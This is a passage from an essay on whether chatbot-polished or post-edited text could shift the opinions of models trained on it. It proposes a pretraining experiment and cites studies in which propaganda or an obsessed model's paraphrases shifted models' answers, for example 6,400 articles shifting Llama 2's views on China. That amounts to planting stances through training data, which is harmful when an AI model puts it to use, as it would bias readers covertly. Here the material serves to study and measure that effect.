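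Tuning may decide whether the loop between readers and models keeps going. Tsirtsis and colleagues hold the neutral point ν fixed. If a new model instead took its neutral point from the posts in the worked example, which settled at 0.571, its ν would be 0.571 rather than 0.7, and it would pull opinions up less. If people's starting opinions were still 0.5, their opinions would fall back to about 0.52. If a new generation grew up with 0.557 as its starting opinion, opinion would stay at about 0.56. It would keep climbing towards 0.7 only if something other than the corpus, such as preference tuning, restored the original neutral point in each new model.

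**Some writers now avoid sounding like a machine.** *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, cites research showing that "delve" became less common after people identified it as a sign of AI writing, while less well-known signs, such as "significant", kept spreading. In the thesis's own experiment, people took turns editing a news article to make it read as more human. Each tried to differ from a simulated model that had already learned the previous participants' techniques. They found new changes to make in every planned round, but the vocabulary became steadily less varied.

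Such editing might disrupt whatever a model's wording carries, but it does little to undo a shift in stance. For example, a resident who deletes "delve" from a letter polished by a model can easily miss that the model also changed "should" to "could".

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments compares the stances of a model trained on realistic polished or post-edited text with those of a model trained on the unedited originals. The editing studies examine only the finished text, and the training studies use propaganda, invented stories, or paraphrases by a model deliberately given an obsession.

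The experiment could start with opinion pieces, letters and comments on a few dozen contested issues, all written before chatbots were common. Researchers would prepare several versions of each text.

| Version | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The original | Baseline |
| Corrected by a human copy-editor | Shows the effect of cleaner prose |
| Polished by a chatbot after an ordinary request | Shows the overall effect of AI polishing |
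| Paraphrased by a chatbot, keeping only paraphrases with the same stance as the original | Shows the effect of the model's wording |

To study post-editing, the researchers would need to recruit new writers, because they can't ask people who wrote old letters to rework a chatbot's draft. They would record each writer's view on every issue, then randomly choose which issues the writer covers alone and which by editing a chatbot's draft until it matches that view.

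The researchers would start with identical copies of a partly trained model and continue pretraining each on the same ordinary web text, mixed with an equal amount of one of the versions. They would repeat each run several times, because results can vary by chance, and vary the share of edited text from perhaps 1% to 30% to measure the effect of dilution. Some of the models should belong to the same family as the chatbot that did the editing, and others to a different family.

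They would then ask every model about the issues in many wordings, before and after identical post-training. They should include some that none of the texts discussed, in case the shift spreads to them. People who don't know which version a model trained on should rate at least a sample of the answers, because automatic scoring could count a chatbot's tone as its opinion.

Cost is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. Each full training run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, but they got most of the same effect by adding documents only in the last 1% of training. A chatbot could quickly polish enough old text for that last stage. The post-edited texts would be the expensive part, although 6,400 articles were enough to shift Llama 2's answers about China. It would probably take more articles to get a shift from ordinary opinion pieces, because their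 lean is weaker.

If training on the polished texts shifted a model's stances but training on the stance-matched paraphrases did not, developers could concentrate on edits that change what a text argues. If the paraphrases also shifted its stances, developers would also need to know which model had edited a text, even when the edit was faithful. If neither set of texts shifted its stances, the result would apply only to the amounts of text and model sizes tested, so the researchers would need to report the smallest shift they could have detected.
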